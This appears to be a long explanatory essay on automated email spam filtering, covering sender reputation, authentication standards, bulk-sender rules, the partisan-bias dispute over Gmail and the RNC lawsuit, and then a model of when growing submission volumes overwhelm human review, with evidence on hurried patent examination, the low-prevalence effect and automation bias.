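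Providers responded by automating the judgment of senders, so administrators no longer had to decide whether a particular machine belonged on a list. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that counts how much spam and legitimate mail comes from each IP address and each domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign). It uses these counts to calculate a sender reputation, which can change very quickly, and immediately labels mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam.

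This process is circular, because the counts come partly from users' votes and partly from the filter's own verdicts. If the filter wrongly classes a sender's first messages as spam, the sender's reputation falls and the filter is more likely to class the next messages as spam too. Recipients can break the cycle by pressing "Not Spam", but only if they find the messages.

### Tests for being human

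Spammers could avoid a bad reputation by sending from free services that had a good one, such as Gmail, where they used programs to open thousands of accounts. Providers tried to stop this with CAPTCHAs, but the spammers passed the distorted letters on to people to solve. Some solvers were paid. Others, according to Taylor and colleagues, helped unwittingly while trying to reach content on another website.

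A CAPTCHA shows at best that a person is present, which is little evidence of what the account is for. It also replaced little human judgment. No free service could have interviewed everyone who wanted an account, so software was making a decision that nobody had made before.

### Proving where a message comes from

Three standards, all explained in Yahoo's *FAQs* for senders, now make up for part of what SMTP lacks. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain adds a digital signature, which shows that the domain takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered it since. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner specify what should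 happen to mail that fails.

Suppose a fraudster sends mail that appears to come from a bank. The message may pass SPF and DKIM, because the fraudster has set up both for his own domain, which the recipient never sees. It fails DMARC, because neither check authenticates the bank's domain in the "From" line. If the bank has published a policy of rejecting such mail, Yahoo's servers refuse it.

Spammers can still register a new domain and authenticate it properly. When Sender ID, a rival standard backed by Microsoft, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. Authentication identifies the domain behind a message but doesn't show whether its owner is honest. It is useful mainly because mail providers can then tie a sender's reputation to its domain name, which a legitimate business keeps for years, and not only to an IP address, which might belong to someone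 else next week.

It also lets the domain's owner, rather than the sender or recipient of a particular message, decide in advance what happens to every message that fails. Yahoo tells other providers to reject mail that falsely claims to come from Yahoo addresses, and admits that this interferes with some long-standing uses that the account holder has authorised but no server can verify.

### One message on its way to the inbox

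A small theatre might use a mailing company with many other customers to email its new programme to 6,000 subscribers at a large email provider. Email providers don't publish the exact order of their checks, some of which overlap, but their documents describe most of the route a message takes.

When the mailing company's server connects, the provider at first knows little beyond its IP address. The provider can check the address against blocklists, see whether the Domain Name System lists a matching name for it, and count how much email it has sent recently. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Outlook.com may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, which change over time and are common among home internet customers. If the provider refuses the connection, the mailing company's server gets an error code, and the email doesn't reach subscribers' inboxes or spam folders.

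Most filtering used to consist of judging the sender at the connection, before the server had read any of the text. In 2011 Yahoo refused about 80% of incoming mail this way, so its content classifiers examined only about one message in five. Storm's pharmacy advertisements had been refused at a similar rate in 2008. Checking an address takes far less computation than analysing a message, and better writing cannot help a spammer whose server is refused. But the messages refused at the connection were the easy ones. The remaining fifth contained nearly all the legitimate mail, along with the spam that was hardest to tell apart from it.

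If the provider accepts the connection, it next checks the sender's reputation. Yahoo considers the record of the IP address, the domain, the links in the message and the wider network that the address belongs to. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, everyone who sends from a shared IP address also shares its reputation. If another customer of the mailing company has been sending junk, that may count against the theatre's mail. The domains using the address also share a sending quota, and they all have to stop sending when it runs out.

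SPF needs only the IP address and the return address that the server announces, so the provider can check it early. The provider can check DKIM only after the whole message arrives, because the signature covers the content. The content classifier can then examine the wording, links and attachments. CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019) quotes Neil Kumaran, a product manager at Google, who wrote that "every email has thousands of potential signals". He argued that a message can share some features with spam without being spam, and that machine learning can weigh all the signals together.

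Finally, the message goes into the inbox or the spam folder. It is less likely to go to spam if the theatre's address is in the subscriber's contacts, and if the subscriber has blocked an address, that overrides Yahoo's decision. Subscribers who don't want the programme may report it, which affects the theatre's next mailing.

The same email system can delegate some decisions to filters more fully than others. Recipients can still retrieve a message from the spam folder, but if the server refuses it at the connection, only the sender can appeal. Yahoo lets senders submit a support request and may adjust their reputation after a review, but it does not promise that their mail will reach the inbox.

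### The rules for bulk senders

Authentication was largely voluntary until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began enforcing new requirements. Everyone who writes to a personal Gmail account now needs SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders need both, as well as DMARC, and their marketing mail must let people unsubscribe with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting mail from all of a domain's subdomains together. A domain that reaches that volume once remains a bulk sender permanently. With 6,000 Gmail subscribers, the theatre would become a bulk sender on its first mailing.

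Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. For the theatre, those limits are 6 and 18 complaints. Delivery starts to suffer above 0.1%. Above 0.3%, the sender also can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks the rules.

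Yahoo treats anyone who sends "a significant volume" of email as a bulk sender but declines to specify a threshold. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. Messages from these domains must pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks or they go to the junk folder, and Microsoft may later start rejecting them.

These rules make part of the decision unusually easy to understand. A sender that Outlook.com rejects gets an error message saying that its domain "does not meet the required authentication level", and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains how to find and fix the problem. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders whether they comply with each requirement. Providers can be open about this part of the filter, despite their contest with spammers, because knowing an authentication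 rule doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

But compliance doesn't guarantee delivery. Neither Google nor Yahoo keeps a list of approved senders whose mail always gets through, and Google acknowledges that its filter may mark some legitimate messages as spam. The hardest decisions to explain are those that send mail to spam even though the sender passes every published check. Google can review such cases, but bulk senders must meet all the requirements before they can ask. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, which responds to questions from retailers, charities and political groups, says that the company relies on machine learning powered by user feedback, but this wouldn't tell the theatre why its programme went to spam.

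### Language models in the filter

Google has added several kinds of machine learning to Gmail's filter in recent years. In 2019, according to CircleID, Google credited its machine learning software, TensorFlow, with blocking nearly 100 million more spam messages a day. Ars Technica's *Gmail’s AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (2023) describes an upgrade against text written in look-alike characters, a later form of the disguised letters of 2003. One reason to let machines find the patterns is that malicious files change too quickly for people to write a rule for each. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

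Google added a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Gmail's filter in 2024. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a post from that December, the company said it had trained the model on phishing, malware and spam, and that the model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Users correct the filter mainly by reporting spam, and a model now reviews those reports on a scale that no human staff could match. Shortly before Black Friday that year, Google introduced another model that "acts like a supervisor for our existing AI defenses", according to a company statement quoted in Android Central's *Gmail now uses a new AI model*. When one of those defences flags a risky message, the new model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply. Google's engineers had once named a simple neural network as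 a classifier that couldn't provide reasons for its decisions, and the filter now contains far larger networks and another model that directs them.

The published results are hard to interpret. In 2019, Google claimed to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that was still true in 2024, a new model could not have increased the blocked share of all spam by 20%, because less than 0.1% was left to catch. The 20% may refer to one part of the filter or one type of spam. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. That is closer to what users care about, but people report only the scams they notice, so more convincing scams would also lead to fewer reports.

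Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail still blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so a miss rate of 0.1% would let through about 14 million a day. The 99.9% figure is plausible for crude spam, since Gmail had already kept out nearly all of Storm's pharmacy mail in 2008. Google gives no total for incoming mail alongside these figures, so they don't show what share of it is now spam. They also don't show how much legitimate mail Gmail blocks, since a filter could reach a 100% block rate by blocking every message.

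## What did machine filtering of email cost, and who controls it?

Without filters, email would be close to unusable. Rao and Reiley estimate that people would receive 100 to about 300 times as much spam, and they put Yahoo's spending on filtering at about $0.10 per user per year. They value users' time at $25 an hour, so ten cents equals about 14 seconds. A filter therefore covers its cost if it saves each user from deleting three spam messages a year, at five seconds each.

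That sum leaves out the harm to senders whose mail goes missing, recipients who were waiting for it, and small organisations that want to run their own mail servers.

### Wanted mail that goes missing

Wrongly blocked mail is hard to count, because the recipient often doesn't know it existed. In tests, early filters built by Sahami and colleagues and by Graham blocked less than 2% of legitimate messages, but each test used one person's mail. Newsletters and appeals that people have signed up for are harder to classify.

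Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, tested how spam filters treated campaign email during the 2020 American election. They opened 102 new accounts, divided equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates. In the accounts the researchers left untouched, Outlook sent 95.8% of the Democrats' emails and 75.4% of the Republicans' to the spam folder. Gmail sent 8.2% of the Democrats' and 67.6% of the Republicans' there. The researchers had signed up for all of these emails, but each account received about 20 a day and they never opened any, so the rates for ordinary mail are probably much lower.

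The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, instead used data from three advocacy groups and the petition company Change.org on how many subscribers opened their emails. From early 2018 the open rate among Gmail users fell by at least 47% relative to subscribers with other providers, and the drop lasted. The groups said the drop hurt donations and calls to action. But open rates don't show where the unopened messages went. Gmail could have put them in the spam folder or under a secondary tab, and some subscribers may have seen them and lost interest.

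Neither method reveals much about mail that a server refuses at the connection, because Iqbal and colleagues could count only messages that arrived. If a server refuses a small firm's reply, the person waiting for it won't find it in the spam folder. The only trace is an error notice at the firm, perhaps in a log that nobody reads.

### Why filtering favours the largest providers

A filter costs about as much to design for a thousand users as for a hundred million. At ten cents per account per year, a provider with 300 million accounts would have $30 million a year for engineers and computers, while a college with 5,000 accounts would have $500.

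The large provider also learns about new scams faster. If a scam reaches 1% of accounts at both and 2% of those recipients report it, the large provider gets 60,000 reports and the college gets one. The college can buy a commercial filter or subscribe to a blocklist, but then the vendor or the list's operator decides what to block.

In their working paper, Reiley and Rao name these economies of scale as one reason a few companies came to provide most people's email. The combined share of the three largest webmail firms rose from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. Free storage and convenience also attracted users, so filtering can't be the only cause of that increase.

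People who run their own servers have the same difficulty with incoming spam, and more difficulty with outgoing mail, because they need large providers to accept it. A provider may refuse mail from a home server because its IP address changes, or distrust a rented server because a spammer uses the same network. It is also hard to build a good reputation by sending only a few messages. If someone sends 100 emails to Gmail users in a week and one recipient reports spam, the complaint rate is 1%, more than three times the limit Google sets for bulk senders. The easiest solution is to pay a large company to send the mail, which further concentrates email in the hands of large companies.

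Concentration also changed who has a say in the filtering rules. When email servers relied on shared blocklists, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), people debated in technical forums and in court who could list a sender, on what grounds, and how the sender could get off the list. Once Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled a large part of the world's email, their internal filtering decisions in effect set the standard for everyone. A sender blocked by Gmail can lose a large part of its audience, whereas a block by one small server used to affect only a few readers.

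### Did Gmail's filter favour Democrats?

American politicians have turned this into a partisan dispute, and the study by Iqbal and colleagues is the main evidence in it. Between July and November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Gmail's spam rate was 59.4 percentage points higher for Republicans than for Democrats. Outlook's and Yahoo's rates were higher for Democrats, by 20.4 and 14.2 points. Outlook marked a larger share of Republican mail as spam than Gmail did, but it marked an even larger share of Democratic mail.

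To test whether differences between the two parties' emails explained the gap, the researchers used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated how likely each email was to come from one party, based on features such as length, readability, links and capital letters, and the researchers paired emails from opposite parties that had nearly equal estimates. They then repeated the matching using words typical of particular topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, and the researchers concluded that the sender's affiliation appeared to play some role.

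The matching doesn't establish that, because it leaves out the reputation of each campaign's domain, complaints from other recipients and how the campaign got its addresses, which can all affect delivery regardless of an email's content. The team knew only the sending servers' IP addresses, and set those aside because four marketing companies sent over 80% of each party's mail and a filter was unlikely to penalise companies of that size. But only two of the four served both parties, and campaigns that share a mailing company can still have very different complaint records. Gmail also marked a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both. This fits a filter that reacts to how campaigns send their mail, although it can't explain the whole gap.

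Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to believe that the companies had tried to influence voters. They suggested that the filters might have learned from some voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and then applied what they learned to everyone's email. MediaPost reported that one of them, Muhammad Shahzad, later said the study did not show anyone deliberately trying to swing elections. Shahzad also stressed that the bias appeared in new accounts' default behaviour and changed sharply once the team simulated users' preferences, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*.

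The simulation used separate groups of four accounts per provider. In Gmail it had these results:

| What the researchers did | Democratic email sent to spam | Republican email sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left the accounts untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved everything from the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved everything from spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

A Gmail user who wanted Republican email could therefore get nearly all of it after moving it out of the spam folder a few times. Reading the messages without moving them made almost no difference at any of the three providers. Moving them also had little effect at Outlook, where spam rates fell by only 5 percentage points for Democratic email and 8.3 for Republican email.

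In a statement quoted by Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, a Google spokesman gave the company's standard reply that Gmail's filters look at signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology". The gap between the parties can still be real even if this is true. If one party's emails attract more complaints, a neutral rule will block more of them, including copies sent to people who wanted them.

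### In court

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, accusing it of suppressing the committee's emails because of its political views (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC later added that it had aimed its emails at people who had recently engaged with them, that Google's own data showed an acceptable complaint rate, and that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more emails (Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*). The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show why the filter's treatment of the emails changed.

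Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case, calling the claim of bad faith "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). In reasoning reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court treated spam as material covered by Section 230, a federal law that protects online services when they block in good faith what they consider objectionable. When the RNC returned with new allegations, the court rejected the Section 230 defence but still dismissed the case, because the complaint did not meet the requirements of the laws it relied on.

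The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the RNC's spam-filtering suit against Google on 16 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports that the court ruled Google was not a common carrier under California law, a category that includes airlines and taxis. The RNC couldn't sue under the state's anti-discrimination law because it was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one. It also failed to show a special relationship with Google, and the judges worried that a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful filtering. They refused an injunction because, by the RNC's own account, the problem had ended in 2022. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the evidence of partisan bias was never credible, expected the RNC to appeal to the Supreme Court.

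The ruling leaves most senders with little chance of winning in court, since they are rarely customers of the provider that blocks them. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google in the appeal, argued that courts are not equipped to second-guess a filter that relies on shifting probabilities. Because the case was dismissed, it never reached trial, where Google might have had to explain publicly how its filter treated the RNC's mail.

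### The fundraising link that counted as suspicious

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025 over WinRed, the platform Republicans use to collect online donations. Gmail was putting a red warning on emails with WinRed links. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, complained that emails with links to ActBlue, the Democrats' platform, got no warning.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, took up the complaint on 28 August. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, its chairman, Ferguson (2025), told Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice, because consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose. He relied on news reports and on comments that Republican committees and others had sent to the agency, but offered no measurements. He warned that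 an investigation could follow, but the FTC does not appear to have brought a case since. TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters* reports Google's reply that its filters apply equally to everyone.

People who track spam had a less political explanation. They run spamtraps, email addresses that nobody signs up with, so mail that reaches one suggests the sender bought or harvested its list. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that WinRed's emails reached spamtraps run by the Estonian company Koli-Lõks far more often than ActBlue's. SURBL, a widely used blocklist of web domains that appear in spam, had similar data. Its chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said the emails' content didn't matter to him. When WinRed asked why SURBL had marked some of its domains as a risk, he suggested likely causes, and by his account WinRed replied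 only that he was interfering with American elections.

Trap hits are a raw count, so a sender with more mail will hit more traps even if its lists are no worse. Still, they are better evidence about sending habits than anything in the 2022 study, and they don't depend on Google. They also suggest that a careful candidate could suffer from another campaign's bad list, because many campaigns link to the same donation platform and one bad list can damage that link's reputation for all of them.

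Google stopped using SURBL, an outside blocklist, on 15 September 2025. According to WinRed, Google later told Ferguson that it would no longer use any such blocklists. WinRed counted this as a victory over foreign interference, since SURBL is Dutch and Spamhaus, another blocklist operator, is based in Andorra.

The economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated in a July 2026 study that filtering cost Republican fundraisers 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, according to Barrabi (2026), *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. From 30 June to 15 September 2025, first-time donations through WinRed ran 75% below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Earlier, from February to April, they ran 83% below normal at Outlook alone. Google disputes the method, and the study doesn't establish that political bias was the cause, as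 Mac Ghlionn (2026) concedes in an otherwise sympathetic column, *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias*.

The total works out at about $823 per missing donation, which is a lot for a first online gift. It may include money these donors would have given later. The spread across three rival companies is more informative, because it fits a shared cause, such as a blocklist or WinRed's own sending, better than a political decision inside Google. The donations are also evidence that some recipients welcomed the emails, but not that the filter misjudged the mailing. If one recipient in 1,000 gives money and five report spam, the fundraiser and the mail provider can each reasonably think the other is wrong.

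### A separate lane for campaigns

In August 2026 Google announced a programme to help verified political senders get past Gmail's spam filter. It had run a similar pilot from September 2022 to January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explains that Google had proposed to judge mail from the pilot's participants by recipients' direct feedback instead of its standard spam detection. Google said the Republican National Committee never signed up.

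The new version began on 8 September 2026. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that candidates, parties and political action committees must register with an election authority, pass identity and background checks, and keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days. A campaign that writes to a million Gmail users can therefore collect almost 3,000 complaints per mailing and stay in the programme. Participants must also follow the usual rules for bulk senders, according to *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026), a post on the email industry blog Spam Resource. Other bulk senders face the same 0.3% limit, but Google doesn't promise to deliver their mail if they stay under it.

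The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic fundraiser, called this a "VIP lane" and blamed Republican pressure for it. Some Democrats feared it would help committees that raise money and spend little of it on campaigns. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, thought it might finally show whether her party's emails went to spam because of politics or poor sending habits.

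The programme matters more because American law places few limits on political email. The federal anti-spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, doesn't cover it, apparently because the drafters feared a free-speech challenge (Slawson, 2024). Filters were therefore one of the few restraints on campaigns. Charities and advocacy groups organised under sections 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) of the tax code can't join the programme, according to NGP VAN, a company that sells campaign software. An advocacy group like those The Markup studied could still lose half its Gmail readers and have no recourse.

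### What users and senders can still do

Users have the most direct control. They can add a sender to their contacts, block an address, or move a message out of the spam folder. How much this helps depends on the provider, and in 2020 it differed between Gmail and Outlook.

Google's dashboards show senders their complaint rates and whether they comply with its published rules. The dashboards also used to show how Google rated each sender's domain and IP address, from bad to high. Google withdrew those ratings on 30 September 2025, according to Spam Resource's *Google* (2025). A sender can now pass every check on the dashboards without knowing how Google rates it.

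A sender on an outside blocklist can ask the operator why it was listed and request removal. WinRed got an explanation from SURBL but was not satisfied with it. If Google has stopped using outside blocklists, as WinRed says, the campaign against those lists has moved more of the decision into Google's own filter, where senders can learn less about it.

Political pressure has achieved more than litigation. The RNC had won nothing in court after four years, while Google dropped a blocklist within three weeks of Ferguson's letter and opened the new lane a year later. Google says the programme is meant to give campaigns and users long-term clarity, so pressure may not be the only reason for it. A small theatre has no party committee or federal regulator to put pressure on Google on its behalf.

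### Why most people put up with it

Email falls at several points on the scale of delegation. The filter only sorts mail for people who check their spam folder, but its decisions have no usable appeal for those who never open it. When mail is refused at the connection, only the sender can appeal. Iqbal and colleagues believe that users very rarely open their spam folders, which would put much of the world's email near the top of the scale even though the software lets everyone check.

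Few users object, probably because most mistakes do them little harm. A missing newsletter rarely matters, and someone with an urgent message will usually write again or call. The mistakes are also common enough that people know about them. Users are often told to check their spam folder, where they can find and correct some of the filter's mistakes.

Senders who depend on volume can notice when a filter diverts their mail. A political campaign can see the effect of thousands of missed appeals in that week's donations, while a voter who misses one appeal for money may never notice. That may be why complaints about Gmail have come mainly from fundraisers and seldom from the supporters whose mail it diverted.

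## At what point does human review give way?

Patent offices, courts and scientific journals promise that a qualified person will examine what people send them, which nobody expects of an email provider, and they have limited hours to do it.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as an inequality. V is the number of items that arrive in a period. L is the time a reviewer needs to examine one item as thoroughly as the institution requires. C is the institution's review capacity, the reviewing time it has available in that period. Real review is possible only if

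V × L ≤ C

Suppose ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week, and each item takes three hours to review. Together they can review 100 items a week. If 150 arrive, they can review 100 properly, or review all 150 but spend only two hours on each.

Easily generated text raises V, and Naito thinks it may raise L too. He divides L into three tasks: classifying a passage's statement (as a fact, an inference or an opinion, for instance), judging it, and responding, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI mainly shortens the judging. Naito also expects reviewers to take longer over a text when they don't know where it came from, but nobody has measured this.

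He applies the condition only where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an item is correct, a person or institution is accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit. Patent examination, court filings and peer review meet all four requirements. A hospital that uses AI to help diagnose its own patients does not, because its number of patients limits how many cases there are to review.

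### When growth overtakes hiring

Let the load, V × L, start at W₀ and grow by a fraction g each year. Naito assumes that capacity starts at C₀ and grows in a straight line, because an institution can hire and train only so many people a year. If each year's addition is a fraction a of the original capacity, load reaches capacity after t years, when

W₀(1 + g)^t = C₀(1 + at)

Write s for C₀/W₀, the number of times over that the institution could do its work at the start. Dividing by W₀ and taking logarithms gives

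t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

If s is above 1 and g is above zero, this equation has exactly one positive solution, because compound growth eventually overtakes any straight line. Extra capacity affects the answer only through a logarithm, so even a large increase adds little time. The growth rate matters much more because it is in the denominator.

The table applies Naito's formulas to an institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs while its load grows by 30% a year.

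| What the institution does | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 |
| Adds 10% of its original capacity every year | 3.9 |
| Halves the growth of the load, to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Doubles its capacity once | 5.3 |
| Increases its capacity by 20% a year, compounded | 8.7 |
| Removes 95% of the load once | 14.1 |
| Increases its capacity by 30% a year, compounded | Never |

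At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity therefore delays the point at which human review gives way by 2.6 years, and removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4, according to Naito. These gains are the same however much spare capacity the institution has at the start. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time remaining, so it helps most when an institution acts early.

Naito calls the condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis". He has not fitted it to any institution's records, and the 30% growth rate is an illustration. He considers growth of 10% to 27% a year in total submissions plausible while AI use is spreading, but not established. The load would also have to keep compounding. At 30% a year, it takes 11.4 years to grow twentyfold, and a flood may level off long before that. Clarkesworld's submissions, excluding banned stories, grew by about 12% between 2024 and 2025.

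### Four ways to respond

Once the load exceeds capacity, an institution can admit less, look less closely, judge by a proxy or automate the first cut.

Clarkesworld reduced its intake by closing submissions in 2023, and Naito wants institutions to cap how much work reaches their reviewers. Public bodies have less freedom to do this. In 2007 the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule limiting how many claims an application could make as of right, but rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge. An institution that can't refuse anything can let a queue form. If 150 items arrive each week and reviewers finish 100, the backlog after a year is 2,600 items, or 26 weeks' work.

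Reviewers under pressure can start to hurry, so review can become less careful without anyone in charge deciding that it should. Reviewers may also judge by a proxy such as the author's employer or reputation, much as email providers use sender reputation. Such proxies are quick to use and often informative, but they put newcomers with no record at a disadvantage.

Automating the initial screening is often the easiest response. The institution doesn't have to turn anyone away openly, change a law or train new staff, and screening each additional item costs very little. It can still say that it considers everything it receives. People whom the software wrongly rejects seldom learn why, so its mistakes are slow to show up in complaints.

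In the example, software that rejects 50 of the 150 items leaves reviewers their full three hours for each of the other 100. The 50 rejected items get no human review unless somebody checks them, which at half an hour each would take 25 hours, enough time to review eight other items. The relief is temporary if submissions keep growing. With 30% more the next year, 195 arrive each week, and software that still rejects a third passes on 130. To get back to 100, the institution has to reject more, which usually means rejecting more honest work.

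### Can machines check what machines write?

If software does the checking, capacity need not grow in a straight line, because an institution can buy more machine checking as easily as senders can buy more machine writing. Under Naito's mathematics, if capacity compounds at a rate h, load overtakes it only if writing grows faster than checking (g > h), and does so after ln s / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] years.

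Naito replies that an AI checker is probabilistic and makes mistakes, so something has to check it. If that is another AI, it needs checking too, and the chain ends with a person whose time is limited. Anyone who signs off on an unchecked AI's verdict is certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

People can check an AI filter without repeating all its work, which weakens this reply. If the filter is wrong about 2% of the time, a random sample of roughly 750 verdicts is enough to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point, whether it handles 100,000 items or ten million. The people checking the sample need a reliable way to recognise errors and must repeat the exercise as senders adapt, but their work doesn't grow in proportion to the volume. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and institutions don't have a second person repeat all their work.

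Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can come close to human ones on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a language model that rated answers to surgical patients' questions, and its ratings closely matched physicians'. The paper also warns that when one AI evaluates another, both may make the same mistakes.

In some fields, errors do little harm, and an institution may need only a known error rate. A mail provider can tolerate misfiling one newsletter in 50. In others, software can check for errors. It can look up whether a cited court case exists, although deciding whether the case supports the argument is harder. Naito excludes both kinds of field from his theory, and concedes that the theory would lose its force if machines could verify a growing share of what people submit.

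His reply holds up best where a single error can do serious harm. Checking a sample shows how often the checker is wrong, but it doesn't identify the errors outside the sample, which grow in number with the volume. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate. Each decision is more reliable, but the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals.

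### What examiners do with less time

The best evidence on hurried review comes from American patent examiners. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million applications that the Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on each application, and each promotion cut the time allowed by roughly 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, examiners on the lowest grade studied were allowed 45.1 hours and those on the highest were allowed 23.4. Because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, the researchers could compare the same examiners' decisions from grade to grade.

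The share of applications an examiner granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between the lowest grade and the highest, depending on how the researchers allowed for experience. The average across all examiners was 68%. Examiners with less time also based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness, meaning that the invention is too small a step beyond what is already known. Obviousness is especially slow to establish because it can require combining several earlier documents. The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, those patented by examiners on the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices, which spend more on each application.

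Promotion also changes supervision. Examiners on the top grades can sign off on decisions themselves, so they might grant more because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision, though Frakes and Wasserman can't rule out that supervisors informally reviewed decisions less closely. Experience doesn't explain the pattern either, since grant rates tended to fall the longer examiners stayed on a grade and to jump at the next promotion.

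The examiners erred towards granting because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it, which takes more work. For a magazine or an employer, a form rejection is quickest, so they would probably reject more submissions or applications when short of time. In both cases, hurried reviewers would tend to make whichever decision takes the least effort to justify.

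### Errors that are rarely there

Reviewers can miss what they are looking for even when they have enough time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people remained about equally able to tell them from everything else, but wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true average may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Professional searchers such as radiologists and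 airport screeners did not reliably do better than novices.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

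A filter makes errors rare for the people who check its work. The better the filter, the less junk there is among the items it admits. During a flood, genuine items are also rare among those it blocks, so anyone reviewing the blocked items expects to see junk.

The experiments used images, and reading a legal brief is a different task. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right, but few document reviewers get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift was in the opposite direction, and people counted more borderline cases as targets when real ones became scarce. An editor working under those conditions might start to suspect honest writers.

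### Trusting the machine's suggestion

When a filter also recommends a decision, reviewers may give the recommendation too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

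Some of that drop reflects the loss of helpful advice, and users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But these were specialists reading the kind of image they read at work, and when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

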